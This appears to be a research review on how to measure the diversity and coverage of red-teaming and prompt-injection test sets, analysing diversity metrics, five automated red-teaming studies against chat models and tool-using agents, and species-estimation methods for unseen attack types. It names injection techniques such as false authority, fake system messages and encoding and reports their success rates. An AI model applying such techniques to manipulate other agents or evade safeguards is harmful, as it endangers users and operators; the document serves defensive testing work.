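The next step is to compute the Shannon entropy of each item's shares, −(sum of fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ over j), and add up the entropies of all the items. For example, the prompt P from the earlier toy embedding has cosine distances of 0.20, 0.40 and 1.00 to Q, R and S, so its shares are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, and its entropy is 0.90. If the three distances were equal, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10.

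In a simplified version of the benchmark's variety test, items in the same category are identical and all categories are equally far apart. With 10 categories, each item has 9,000 equal distances and 1,000 zeros, so its entropy is ln 9,000, or 9.10. With 50 categories, it is ln 9,800, or 9.19. This fivefold increase in categories raises the score by only 1%, but that is enough for a perfect rank correlation.

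Graph Entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the distances. A set of 100 prompts that are light paraphrases of one another, each at a cosine distance of 0.01 from the rest, therefore gets the same score as 100 unrelated prompts, each at a distance of 1 from the rest. Both sets score 100 × ln 99, or about 460. The benchmark was unlikely to expose this problem because its datasets all contain both near and distant items.

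The measure also fails monotonicity. If three prompts are all 1 apart and one distance grows to 2, the score falls from 2.08 to 1.97.

Graph Entropy can also break the rule about adding tests. Suppose a red team adds one new attack to the 100 paraphrases, at a distance of 1 from each of them. The new attack now accounts for half of each paraphrase's total distance, so the shares become much less even. Graph Entropy falls from 460 to 303, even though the set now contains two distinct attacks instead of one.

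### How far the benchmark applies to test sets

The hull's last place is weak evidence against hull volume itself, because Su and colleagues measured the hull's area on a two-dimensional UMAP map, which largely discards the overall scale. The balance test also puts the hull at a disadvantage, because moving items between the same 50 categories leaves the outermost categories in place, so the hull should change little. A measure of how far a test set reaches doesn't need to respond to balance, but it scores lower on this benchmark if it doesn't.

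The axioms are also in tension with the benchmark's balance component. If the items in each category were nearly identical, a measure that satisfies uniqueness and continuity would barely respond to balance, so it would probably do badly on that component. Su and colleagues describe the benchmark and the axioms as complementary, which is fair as long as the tester decides whether balance should count.

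The natural data were also quite unlike attacks. They were Wikipedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters, categorised by topic, whereas jailbreaks can be far longer and often differ in technique rather than topic. A measure that ranks diversity correctly across encyclopedia topics might not do so across attack techniques, especially since results for individual measures differed between encoders even on this data. The topic labels were also noisy. One of the researchers checked 750 of the sentences and found that 18% didn't fit their assigned topic. The share was similar at every level of diversity, so the noise probably made the test harder without favouring any level.

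All the benchmark datasets had the same number of items, so the benchmark, like the axioms, doesn't show how adding items to a test set affects its score. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a difference between two scores is large enough to matter.

The variety test comes closest to a test of coverage. Each dataset in a sequence of five contains all the topics of the one before it, so ordering the datasets by variety also orders them by how much of the final list of 50 topics they cover. This works only because the datasets are nested. A dataset with 50 topics that are equally far apart but not on the list would get about the same diversity score as the last dataset in the sequence, while covering none of the list.

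## What do red-teaming studies report, and do more diverse sets find more failures?

Five red-teaming papers from 2025 and 2026 each use a different main measure of diversity, and none of these measures is Graph Entropy, which did best on text in the benchmark. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures word overlap, and *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how isolated each prompt is in embedding space. The other three rely on categories.

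| Study | Main measure of diversity | Prompts scored | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 1 minus Self-BLEU | All generated prompts | Six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour entropy | All prompts except gibberish | GPT-2 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Share of filled cells in a grid | All generated prompts | Mainly three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
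| He and colleagues | Number and balance of categories | Successful attacks | Agents running mainly on Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Taxonomy coverage and Jaccard distance | First success in each scenario | Agents running on Qwen3.6-35B or Claude Haiku 5.5 |

None of the five papers reports a convex hull volume or a hypervolume among its main results, but five papers are too few to show that nobody has applied these measures to red-team prompts.

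A diversity score can depend on whether a study measures all prompts or only the successful ones. If an attacker spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over ten techniques and only one technique works, the effective number of techniques is 10 for all the prompts but 1 for the successful ones.

### Word overlap and nearest neighbours

Deng and colleagues tested whether an automated red team does better when it writes from the point of view of an invented person. They compared nine conditions, starting from up to 150 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. Their main diversity score, 1 minus Self-BLEU, counts only single words. It averaged 0.592 for the baseline method, RainbowPlus, and between 0.553 and 0.670 for the persona conditions they discuss.

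When every prompt came from the same expert persona, diversity was slightly below the baseline. Deng and colleagues attribute this to elements that all the prompts take from the persona. That is plausible, but prompts that share vocabulary can still contain different attacks.

The score also combines successful and unsuccessful prompts. Of the ten words most distinctive of the baseline's successful prompts, most related to a single attack style, historical scenarios. This suggests that the baseline's successes were concentrated in that style, which its diversity score of 0.592 doesn't show.

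Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark for attackers trained with reinforcement learning. They estimate the density of prompts around each prompt from the distances to its nearest neighbours, then score the prompt as the negative logarithm of that density. The average score estimates the entropy of the prompt distribution. Gibberish can score high because it is isolated from other prompts, so the researchers exclude any prompt that a detector classifies as gibberish. They also recalculate the scores after training, because a prompt that was new early in training may have many neighbours by the end.

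These are sensible precautions, but the experiments were small. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, as both attacker and target, and limited the attacker's text to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The benchmark multiplies each prompt's diversity by the toxicity of the response to get a combined score, and none of the five existing methods scored above 0.5. The researchers then trained a new attacker with the diversity score as part of its reward, and it scored much higher. Since the combined score includes the same diversity score, this doesn't show that the new attacker would be more diverse by any other measure.

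### Grids of risks and styles

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, introduced a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. It keeps the most effective prompt found for each cell. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 evolutionary search method. Empty cells show the red team which combinations it hasn't reached, and a single average distance between prompts can't show this.

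*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* sorts prompts into a grid of 14 risks and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and reports two scores. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt, whether or not that prompt elicits an unsafe response. The QD-Score also accounts for attack success by summing the highest toxicity found in each cell, where toxicity is a judge model's estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe.

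The paper warns against rewarding distance between embeddings, as was done with earlier attackers. They received a bonus for prompts that shared few words with their previous ones or were far from them in embedding space. Both measures depend on the whole text, so an attacker can increase them by changing details that affect neither the style nor the risk. The bonus also doesn't show which combinations are missing. Storing only prompts that are far apart doesn't solve the problem, because a distance threshold that is too low lets in near-copies and one that is too high excludes effective prompts.

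For example, 50 role-play prompts about fraud, each with a different setting and cast of characters, might be far apart in embedding space but would fill only one of the 154 cells. Another 50 prompts could share a template and lie closer together, yet fill 50 cells.

The paper's own method, QDRT, assigns the attacker a cell, which combines a risk category and a style. The attacker's reward for a prompt is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the assigned risk category, and that the prompt has the assigned style. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is only 0.072, so an effective prompt in the wrong style scores low.

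The table shows average coverage on three target models. REINFORCE and GFlowNets are two other ways of training an attacker.

| Method | How it treats diversity | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Keeps the best prompt in each cell | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| REINFORCE | Doesn't reward it | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | Favours diverse embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
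| QDRT | Rewards success in an assigned cell | 96% | 98% | 98% |

GFlowNets left at least a fifth of the grid empty, which fits the argument that diverse embeddings don't guarantee diverse styles and risks. But GFlowNets also filled more cells than REINFORCE on every target, so favouring diverse embeddings may have helped, though the two methods differ in other ways. The main results include no embedding-diversity scores, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a set can have high embedding diversity and low coverage of the grid.

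QDRT also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the same grid they used to evaluate it. To check the labels, they had Qwen3.6-35B, a model with no role in training, relabel the attack styles. On Llama-3.1-8B, the QD-Score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for QDRT and from 80.2 to 71.7 for GFlowNets, so QDRT's lead doesn't depend on one judge. It could still depend on the list of styles, which stayed the same, and the researchers leave tests with other taxonomies to future work.

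Labelling errors are a particular problem for coverage because a single prompt is enough to fill a cell. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts in one style and the judge mislabels 5% of them, spreading the errors evenly across the ten other styles. Each of those styles then gets about five prompts, and the attacker appears to have used all eleven. Requiring a minimum number of prompts per cell, or agreement between two judges, would reduce this error.

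### Categories of successful attacks

He and colleagues count a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment (such as a mailbox or calendar) in which ASPIRE's attack succeeded. The best version found 96 such combinations. The researchers also measure balance with the Gini–Simpson index and a normalised Shannon entropy, calculated separately for methods and consequences.

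With each of four attacking models, ASPIRE's successes had a Gini–Simpson index for methods of 0.66 to 0.68, which is equivalent to about three equally common methods. The equivalent number of equally common consequences ranged from 1.9 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 3.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A count of 96 vulnerabilities can therefore make the attacker's methods seem more varied than they were.

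The researchers overstate the sensitivity of normalised entropy when they write that it heavily penalises the omission of rare categories. If a list has ten categories and the successes fall evenly into nine of them, the normalised entropy is ln 9 / ln 10, or about 0.95. A reader could easily take 0.95 for nearly complete coverage when a whole category is missing.

ASPIRE also proposes many of its own consequences and methods after inspecting the target, so its counts depend on how finely it divides them. Damianakis and Psounis object that results aren't comparable when each study uses its own set of strategies, so they label every attacker's successes with the same taxonomy.

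The main comparison tests AutoPI against three recent attackers (PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo) on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 prompt-injection scenarios for AI agents with tools. The target was Qwen3.6-35B. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each distinct text three times, without being told which attacker had written it. A technique counted if at least two of the three labellings included it.

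AutoPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 22 for PIMiner and 21 for each of the other two. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A technique counts as covered even if it occurs in only one success, so Damianakis and Psounis also report the average Jaccard distance between pairs of successes. This distance is the share of the techniques used in either success that are not used in both. If one attack combines false authority with role-play and another combines false authority with encoding, they share one of three techniques, so their distance is 2/3.

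The average Jaccard distance was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. The researchers note that AutoPI leads partly because its attacks carry fewer labels. For example, if two attackers choose techniques at random from the same list of ten, the average distance is 0.90 for an attacker that uses one technique per attack and 0.65 for one that uses five, although both draw on the whole list equally. Jaccard distances are therefore best compared between attackers with similar numbers of labels per attack.

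### AutoPI's checks

AutoPI generates its attacks from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to measure coverage, so high coverage could reflect how the attacks were made rather than how much they differ. Labelling the finished texts reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it. In AutoPI's basic sweep of the taxonomy, 73% of the successful attacks used the sub-technique that the attacker had been asked to use.

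The researchers also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker, because a larger set of successes usually covers more techniques. As a second check, they used embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Before embedding the texts, they replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder and instructed the encoder to represent rhetorical strategy, not topic. Distances between embeddings should therefore reflect how an attack works more than what it asks for.

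| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean pairwise distance, 98 successes | Vendi Score, 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |

At equal sample size, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from 9 techniques to 2.5. The larger lead comes mainly from techniques that occur in only a few of AutoPI's successes and often drop out of a sample of 98. It isn't a result of sample size, because AutoPI had fewer successes than PIMiner. The rare techniques may be just what a developer wants to know about, but a few labelling errors could add or remove them.

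The embeddings support AutoPI's lead less clearly. AutoPI and PIMiner are nearly tied in the table, and with a second encoder PIMiner is ahead, with a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi Score of 13.9. When the researchers exclude the scenarios that a fixed opening attack already breaks, AutoPI leads with both encoders, and by more than five techniques at equal sample size (26.0 compared with 20.8). AutoPI tries this opening attack first in every scenario, and it accounts for about a quarter of AutoPI's successes. Excluding these scenarios is reasonable for judging what the search adds, but they should be included when measuring the diversity of AutoPI's whole output.

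Comparing attackers at equal sample sizes can also favour those that combine several techniques in one attack. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark of 41 scenarios, each sample contained only eight successful attacks. PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. But PIMiner's attacks had an average of 5.2 technique labels each, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's. When the researchers cut the AgentDojo samples to eight successes, PIMiner also led there, by 14.3 techniques to 10.1, and AutoPI took the lead only at 60 successes or more. Testers should therefore compare coverage at several sample sizes and report the number of labels per attack.

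Damianakis and Psounis use embedding scores only as a check, because trivial changes such as different capitalisation or an irrelevant prefix can inflate the distances between embeddings. These changes do not increase technique coverage, so it is harder to game as long as the labelling is reliable.

### Does diversity predict failures?

A diversity score computed only from successful attacks depends on the failures found, so it can't independently predict them. To test whether diversity predicts failures, a researcher has to score all the prompts, ideally before running them, and compare sets of equal size.

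An older study of this kind on image classifiers, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), compared three diversity measures on four datasets and five neural networks. Geometric diversity uses a determinant to measure the volume spanned by the images' features. Of the other two measures, one uses standard deviations and the other uses how well the images compress together. Many wrong predictions can share a cause, so the researchers grouped similar mispredicted images and treated each group as one fault.

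Geometric diversity best indicated the number of faults, clearly outperforming neuron coverage and related criteria, which measure how much of a network's internal activity the tests trigger. This is encouraging for volume-based measures, but the inputs were natural images, not attacks, and a classifier's mistakes are easier to identify than a language model's harmful responses. None of the five red-teaming papers repeats the experiment with prompts.

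The results of Deng and colleagues allow a rough comparison of diversity and success rate. The condition with the highest success rate (25.7%, compared with 15.3% for the baseline) had a diversity of 0.580, slightly below the baseline's. The most diverse condition, at 0.670, had a success rate of only 16.0%. One condition with generated expert personas improved on the baseline in both respects, with a diversity of 0.632 and a success rate of 22.3%. Across the seven conditions whose averages the researchers discuss, the rank correlation between diversity and success rate is about −0.2, but seven conditions are too few to establish a relationship, and the personas changed much besides diversity.

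However, a success rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attacks exposed. Suppose a red team has 100 attempts. One technique works half the time, nine work 5% of the time, and 90 never work.

| How the red team uses 100 attempts | Expected success rate | Expected number of techniques that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All on the strongest technique | 50% | 1.0 |
| Ten on each of the ten that can work | 9.5% | 4.6 |
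| One on each of all 100 | 0.95% | 0.95 |

The second plan has a much lower success rate than the first but exposes more weaknesses. The third is the most diverse, but it exposes fewer weaknesses than the second because most of its techniques are useless and the red team tries each one only once. So with a fixed budget, more diversity can increase or reduce the number of weaknesses found, depending on which attacks the red team adds and how many attempts each one needs.

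### Comparisons at equal budget

Damianakis and Psounis compared two of AutoPI's search strategies with a limit of 529 attempts per AgentDojo scenario. One strategy repeatedly refined the opening attack, while the other tried every sub-technique in the taxonomy and then reworked the attempts that failed.

| Result | Refining the opening attack | Sweeping the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
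| Techniques with a success after 100 attempts | 20 | 24 |
| Techniques with a success after 529 attempts | 20 | 31 |

The sweep, which was the broader search, broke fewer scenarios than refinement but found more ways to break them. Refinement found no new technique after attempt 100, while the sweep found seven more. Separate runs of the two strategies together broke only slightly more scenarios than a longer refinement run alone (70.6% compared with 68.2%), but they covered 32 techniques instead of 20.

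The result also depends on the opening attack, which the benchmark's authors had written for AgentDojo. On IPI Arena, where the same opening attack broke none of the scenarios, refinement broke 12 and the sweep broke 14. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that concentrating on one attack helps mainly when that attack is already strong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the sweep reworked each failed line at most three times, while refinement made nearly all its attempts on one line.

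ASPIRE shows a similar trade-off between its exploit-only and explore-only searches, which found 24 and 81 unique vulnerabilities. The version that combined them did better than both, with 96 vulnerabilities and a success rate of 52.4%. The paper doesn't state how many tests each version ran. A full run allows each of the two searches up to eight tests per round, so the combined version may have had up to twice the budget. The exploit-only search also had to work from candidates found before testing began, which limited how many vulnerabilities it could discover.

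The budgets in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* are better matched, since the trained attackers had the same number of evaluations and training steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of about 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE. QDRT's attacks were about as effective per cell, but they filled many more cells. QDRT's average was lower than the other two on Gemma-2-9B and higher on Qwen2.5-7B, so filling more cells did not consistently lower average toxicity.

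QDRT's prompts for Gemma-2-9B also had the highest QD-Scores when the researchers tried them on five other models, including GPT-5-Chat, so the set as a whole remained useful against new targets. But the QD-Score is a sum over cells, and QDRT started with more of them filled, so its higher scores don't show that each prompt transferred better.

Diverse attacks may also be more useful for training a system to resist attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt-injection study in which the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added attacks that clustered on two templates to a system's training. They also cite a jailbreak study in which resistance to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more attack skills, even though the amount of data stayed the same. Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a system on AutoPI's attacks, so it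 is not yet known whether the additional techniques would produce the same benefit.

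## Which measures can support a claim of coverage, and what must the claim state?

A developer's claim that a test set covers the attacks on its system can mean several things. The red team may have tried every technique on a list, included a prompt near every large part of the attack space, or just avoided writing the same prompt twice. Each meaning needs its own measure, and readers need information beyond the score itself to interpret it.

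| Claim | Measure that fits it | What the claim must also state |
|---|---|---|
| The set reaches every listed category | Taxonomy coverage | The list, its level of detail, and the number of attacks per category |
| The set leaves no large gap | Ball coverage, and the largest distance from a reference attack to its nearest prompt | The reference space, the encoder and the radius |
| The set spans a range | Convex hull volume, or the lowest and highest value on each axis | The axes and the most extreme prompts |
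| The set doesn't repeat itself | Nearest-neighbour distance or an effective number | The distance below which two prompts count as copies |
| The team has seen most types that a source produces | Sample coverage | The source, the definition of a type, and how the team sampled |

Only taxonomy coverage, ball coverage and sample coverage compare the test set with anything outside it. The other measures can support claims about range or repetition but not about coverage.

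### Where each measure misleads

A test set with one prompt for each of 34 attack techniques has full taxonomy coverage, but one attempt is a weak test of a technique. If a technique works 5% of the time, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, so the set would miss most weaknesses of this kind. The red team would need 59 attempts per technique for a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^59).

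The list of categories has limits too. Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy leaves out where the attacker places the text and what the attacker wants, and their attacker doesn't search for the nonsense suffixes that optimisation programs find. They state that their results don't bound what attackers outside this scope can achieve. They also cite a finding that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences use only two to four of the taxonomy's six classes.

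A test set can have high ball coverage and still miss an entire technique. Suppose 1,980 of 2,000 reference attacks lie within a distance of 0.2 of a test prompt. Coverage is 99%, but the other 20 attacks may all use the same technique. If the largest distance from a reference attack to its nearest test prompt is 0.6, the tester knows that at least one attack is far from every test prompt. However, that figure depends on a single reference attack, which could be a gibberish string. The tester has to read the most distant attacks to see whether they reveal a missing technique.

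Changing the reference space can also reverse a ranking. Paglieri and colleagues compared personas drawn at random from the Nemotron dataset with personas from a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity. The designed generator had higher ball coverage than Nemotron on the training questionnaires (0.68 compared with 0.56) but lower ball coverage on the held-out test questionnaires (0.65 compared with 0.73).

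A hull supports only a claim about range. A red team whose prompts run from 10 to 2,000 words can truthfully say that the set spans those lengths, even if it has no prompts between 50 and 1,900 words.

Mean nearest-neighbour distance can hide repetition. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts have an exact copy in the set, and each of the other 50 is 0.6 from its nearest neighbour. The mean is 0.3, the same as for a set in which every prompt is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. Reporting the share of prompts with an exact copy distinguishes the two sets, because it is 50% in the first and zero in the second.

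### Estimating what the red team hasn't seen

Sample coverage estimates how likely a red team is to meet new types, based on the types it has already seen. Good (1953) published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited its central formula to Alan Turing. If a random sample of n items contains f₁ types that occur exactly once, the probability that the next item belongs to a new type is about f₁/n.

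Suppose a red team draws 1,000 successful attacks independently from one attack generator and sorts them into 60 types, 12 of which occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next successful attack will be of a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the estimated sample coverage is 98.8%.

This works because, if the 1,000 attacks are in random order, the last one is of a type not seen in the other 999 only if that type occurs once in the whole log. The log has 12 such attacks, so the chance is 12 in 1,000. This is the chance that the thousandth attack is of a new type. The chance for the next attack, the 1,001st, is almost the same in a log of this size.

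A standard large-sample formula for the estimate's standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types that occur twice. The standard error here is 0.49 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

The 1.2% also refers to successful attacks, not attempts. The red team can expect to need about 83 more successes (1/0.012) to find a new type. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that means about 830 attempts.

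The same counts give a minimum for the number of types.

1. By Good's formula, the 12 types that occur once have a combined probability of about 2f₂/n, which is also 1.2%. That is 0.1% each on average.
2. The unseen types have a combined probability of about 1.2%.
3. Unseen types are on average no more common than types seen once, so they have at most 0.1% each.
4. There must therefore be at least 1.2/0.1 = 12 unseen types, and at least 72 types in total.

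This is the Chao1 estimator, which in full is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 60 + 0.999 × 144/12 = 71.99,

where S is the number of types seen. Anne Chao published the formula behind it in 1984. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive the bound for a closely related estimator from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, without assuming anything about how common the different types are. The corresponding inequality for this example is

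(sum of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ) × (sum of pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²) ≥ (sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹)²,

where pᵢ is the probability of type i. The sum on the far left is the expected number of unseen types. The next sum is proportional to the expected number of types seen twice, and the sum on the right to the expected number seen once.

Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the number of attack types. Suppose the generator can also produce 10,000 further types, each with a probability of one in ten million. Together they would make up 0.1% of its output, so a log of 1,000 attacks would contain one of them on average. The counts in the log would hardly change, but the true number of types would be over 10,000. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) shows that confidence intervals for the number of types are necessarily one-sided.

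Efron and Thisted (1976) faced this problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur once and 4,343 occur twice. They estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 more words, and explained that no upper bound is possible. Chao's formula gives about 23,800 more from the same counts, so two reasonable lower bounds can differ widely.

### Which log, and which types?

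Both estimates need the raw log of a random sample. If the red team in the example sends every attack twice, no type occurs exactly once. The estimated unseen probability falls to zero and Chao1 falls to 60, although the team has learned nothing new. If the team instead keeps only one attack per type in the log, every type occurs once and the estimated unseen probability is 100%. So neither estimate makes sense for a curated test set whose makers chose how many attacks of each type to include.

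The result also depends on how the team defines a type. If the team sorts the same 1,000 attacks into six broad classes, each class will probably occur many times. The estimated unseen probability is then zero, even though a finer classification gives 1.2%.

When attacks combine techniques, estimating the chance that the next attack contains a new technique requires counting attacks instead of techniques. According to work that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the median hand-collected prompt injection uses three techniques. Suppose 12 techniques each occur once in a log of 1,000 attacks, and four attacks contain three of them each. Dividing 12 by 1,000 still gives 1.2%, but this now means an expected 0.012 new techniques per attack. Only four of the 1,000 attacks contain a technique that occurs once in the log, so the chance that the next attack contains a new technique is about 0.4%.

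A tester can estimate the number of techniques in such a log with Chao2, the related estimator that Chao and Colwell discuss. Chao2 counts how many attacks used each technique, and a single attack can use several. The formula is otherwise the same.

A red team that keeps its generator and settings unchanged can also use the counts to plan further testing. According to a formula that *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes from ecology, another 1,000 successful attacks should reveal about 7.6 more types and reduce the unseen probability from 1.2% to about 0.4%. As a rule of thumb, ecologists don't extrapolate beyond twice the original sample size.

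### Why another attacker may find more

Böhme introduced these estimators to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs and runs software on them to find errors. In his framework, each input corresponds to an animal, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. He tested the estimators on six widely used open-source programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each, and found that their bias was fairly low and decreased as the runs got longer.

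He also showed how to interpret a run that finds no errors. If inputs that expose an error count as species of their own, all of those species are still unseen after such a run. The probability that the next input belongs to an unseen species is therefore at least the probability that it exposes an error. For this reason, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk.

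The bound is an estimate, though, and can be too low. If a red team makes 1,000 failed attempts and sorts them into a few broad categories, no category will occur just once, so the estimated bound is zero. But if the true rate of harmful responses were 0.3%, 1,000 independent attempts would still find none about 5% of the time.

Böhme stresses that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. He compares the fuzzer to a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. In the example with 1,000 successful attacks, suppose the first attacker writes only in English, and a second attacker writes half of its attacks in other languages. If those attacks count as new types, the chance that the second attacker's next attack is of a new type is at least 50%, while the estimate from the first attacker's log is 1.2%.

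The estimates also require a sampling strategy that doesn't change much during the run. An adaptive fuzzer violates this requirement because it keeps inputs that reached new code and generates variants of them. Böhme's experiments used such a fuzzer, and he thought the estimates were still good. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive runs. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches the allowed risk might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer.

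They trace this to the fuzzer's adaptation, which increases the probability of finding a particular error. An attacker who learns from failed attempts has the same advantage. Suppose each attempt initially has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a particular type of attack. A log of 1,000 attempts will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. If the attacker notices a near miss and writes variants of it, the chance might rise to one in ten, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier counts.

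The estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, propose an estimator whose median error is a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who used Good–Turing to decide when to stop would have tested for seven times as long as one who used the new estimator. All these results come from software testing. Red teams that use language models can change strategy more freely than a fuzzer can, so there is little reason to expect smaller errors when the estimators are applied to red teaming.

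### The cost of filling a space

A red team could avoid estimating what is missing by putting an attack in every part of a defined space, but only if the space has few axes. With ten axes, such as length, formality and severity of harm, and ten divisions on each, the space has 10^10 (10 billion) cells. Filling them at one attack per second would take about 317 years. A set of 10,000 attacks can reach at most one cell in a million.

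Convex hull volume does not detect this problem, because the hull of just 1,024 attacks, one at each of the space's 2^10 corners, contains all 10 billion cells.

A smaller reference space makes the claim more modest but feasible. Four axes with three divisions each give 81 cells. To have a 95% chance of detecting a weakness in a cell where 5% of attacks succeed, the red team needs 59 attacks in that cell, or 4,779 across all 81.

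Another option is to cover every pair of features instead of every full combination. Ten axes with ten divisions each give 45 pairs of axes and 100 combinations per pair, or 4,500 feature pairs in total. Each attack covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 attacks, far fewer than the 10 billion needed for every full combination. But a weakness may depend on three features at once, and 100 attacks can cover at most 10% of the 120,000 three-feature combinations.

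### A report that a reader could check

Consider an invented test set of 600 prompt injections against an assistant that reads email. Its report could give the following information.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Reference space | English text in a single email; a published list of eight techniques; a named pool of 5,000 attacks from earlier tests |
| Unit | One email counts as one attack and has one main technique |
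| Encoder | A named model and version, with each attack's goal replaced by a placeholder; a second encoder as a check |
| Radius | A cosine distance of 0.15, with the test that justifies it |
| Sample size | 600 attacks with one attempt each, of which 300 came unfiltered from one generator with fixed settings |
| Success rule | A language model judges each response; its error rates on hand-labelled responses |
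| Uncertainty | 95% intervals by category, and results for both encoders |
| Known gaps | Two listed techniques; other languages; attachments; attacks spread over several emails; adaptive attackers |

The radius needs a justification because the tester could otherwise choose one that gives almost any coverage figure. One way to choose a radius is to check whether nearby attacks have the same outcome.

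In this test set, the judge counted 12.3% of the attacks as successful, so two attacks paired at random have the same outcome about 78% of the time. If pairs less than 0.15 apart had the same outcome 93% of the time, and pairs around 0.30 apart only 79% of the time, a radius of 0.15 would be reasonable, because the result for a tested prompt would help predict the results of untested attacks within that distance. At 0.30 it would barely help, because 79% is only slightly above the rate for random pairs.

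The results by category show much more than the average.

| Technique | Attacks | Attacks with a near-copy | Judged successful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 200 | 140 | 10 (5%) | 3% to 9% |
| False authority | 150 | 30 | 45 (30%) | 23% to 38% |
| Encoding | 100 | 15 | 8 (8%) | 4% to 15% |
| Emotional appeal | 100 | 20 | 2 (2%) | 1% to 7% |
| Fake system message | 45 | 9 | 9 (20%) | 11% to 34% |
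| Hypothetical question | 5 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 43% |
| Split instructions | 0 | – | – | Unknown |
| Threats | 0 | – | – | Unknown |

The set contains attacks for six of the eight techniques, so its taxonomy coverage is 75%. If the claim requires at least 59 attacks per technique, coverage falls to 50%, because only four techniques have that many. The interval for hypothetical questions shows that five failed attempts are weak evidence. The interval for role-play is too narrow because it treats the attempts as independent, although 70% of the role-play attacks have a near-copy.

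Ball coverage is 68%, since 3,400 of the 5,000 attacks in the pool lie within the radius of a prompt. With the second encoder and a radius chosen by the same test, it is 59%. The red team should report both figures. The largest distance from an attack to its nearest prompt is 0.52. The team reads the most distant attacks and finds that most use split instructions, which agrees with the gap in the table.

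Sample coverage applies only to the 300 unfiltered attacks. They contain 24 sub-techniques, of which six occur once and three occur twice. The chance that the generator's next attack uses a new sub-technique is about 2%, with a 95% interval from zero to 4.3%, and the Chao1 estimate of the total is 30 or more. Neither threats nor split instructions appear in the log, so the generator may be unable to write them, in which case the 2% doesn't include them.

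The judge's errors can also create false evidence of coverage. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If FPR is 5%, the judge will report about ten successes in 200 role-play attacks even if none worked. That is exactly the number in the table. A measure that counts a technique as covered after one success would include role-play, possibly because of the judge's mistakes alone. A person should therefore check the successes in any category where the rate is close to FPR.

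The results by category also let readers apply their own weights. Paglieri and colleagues argue that a population covering the full range of possibilities can later be resampled to match any distribution. If the assistant's operator expects half of real attacks to use false authority and half to use fake system messages, the estimated success rate rises from 12.3% to 25%. But reweighting can't estimate the success rate of split instructions or threats, because the red team didn't test them.

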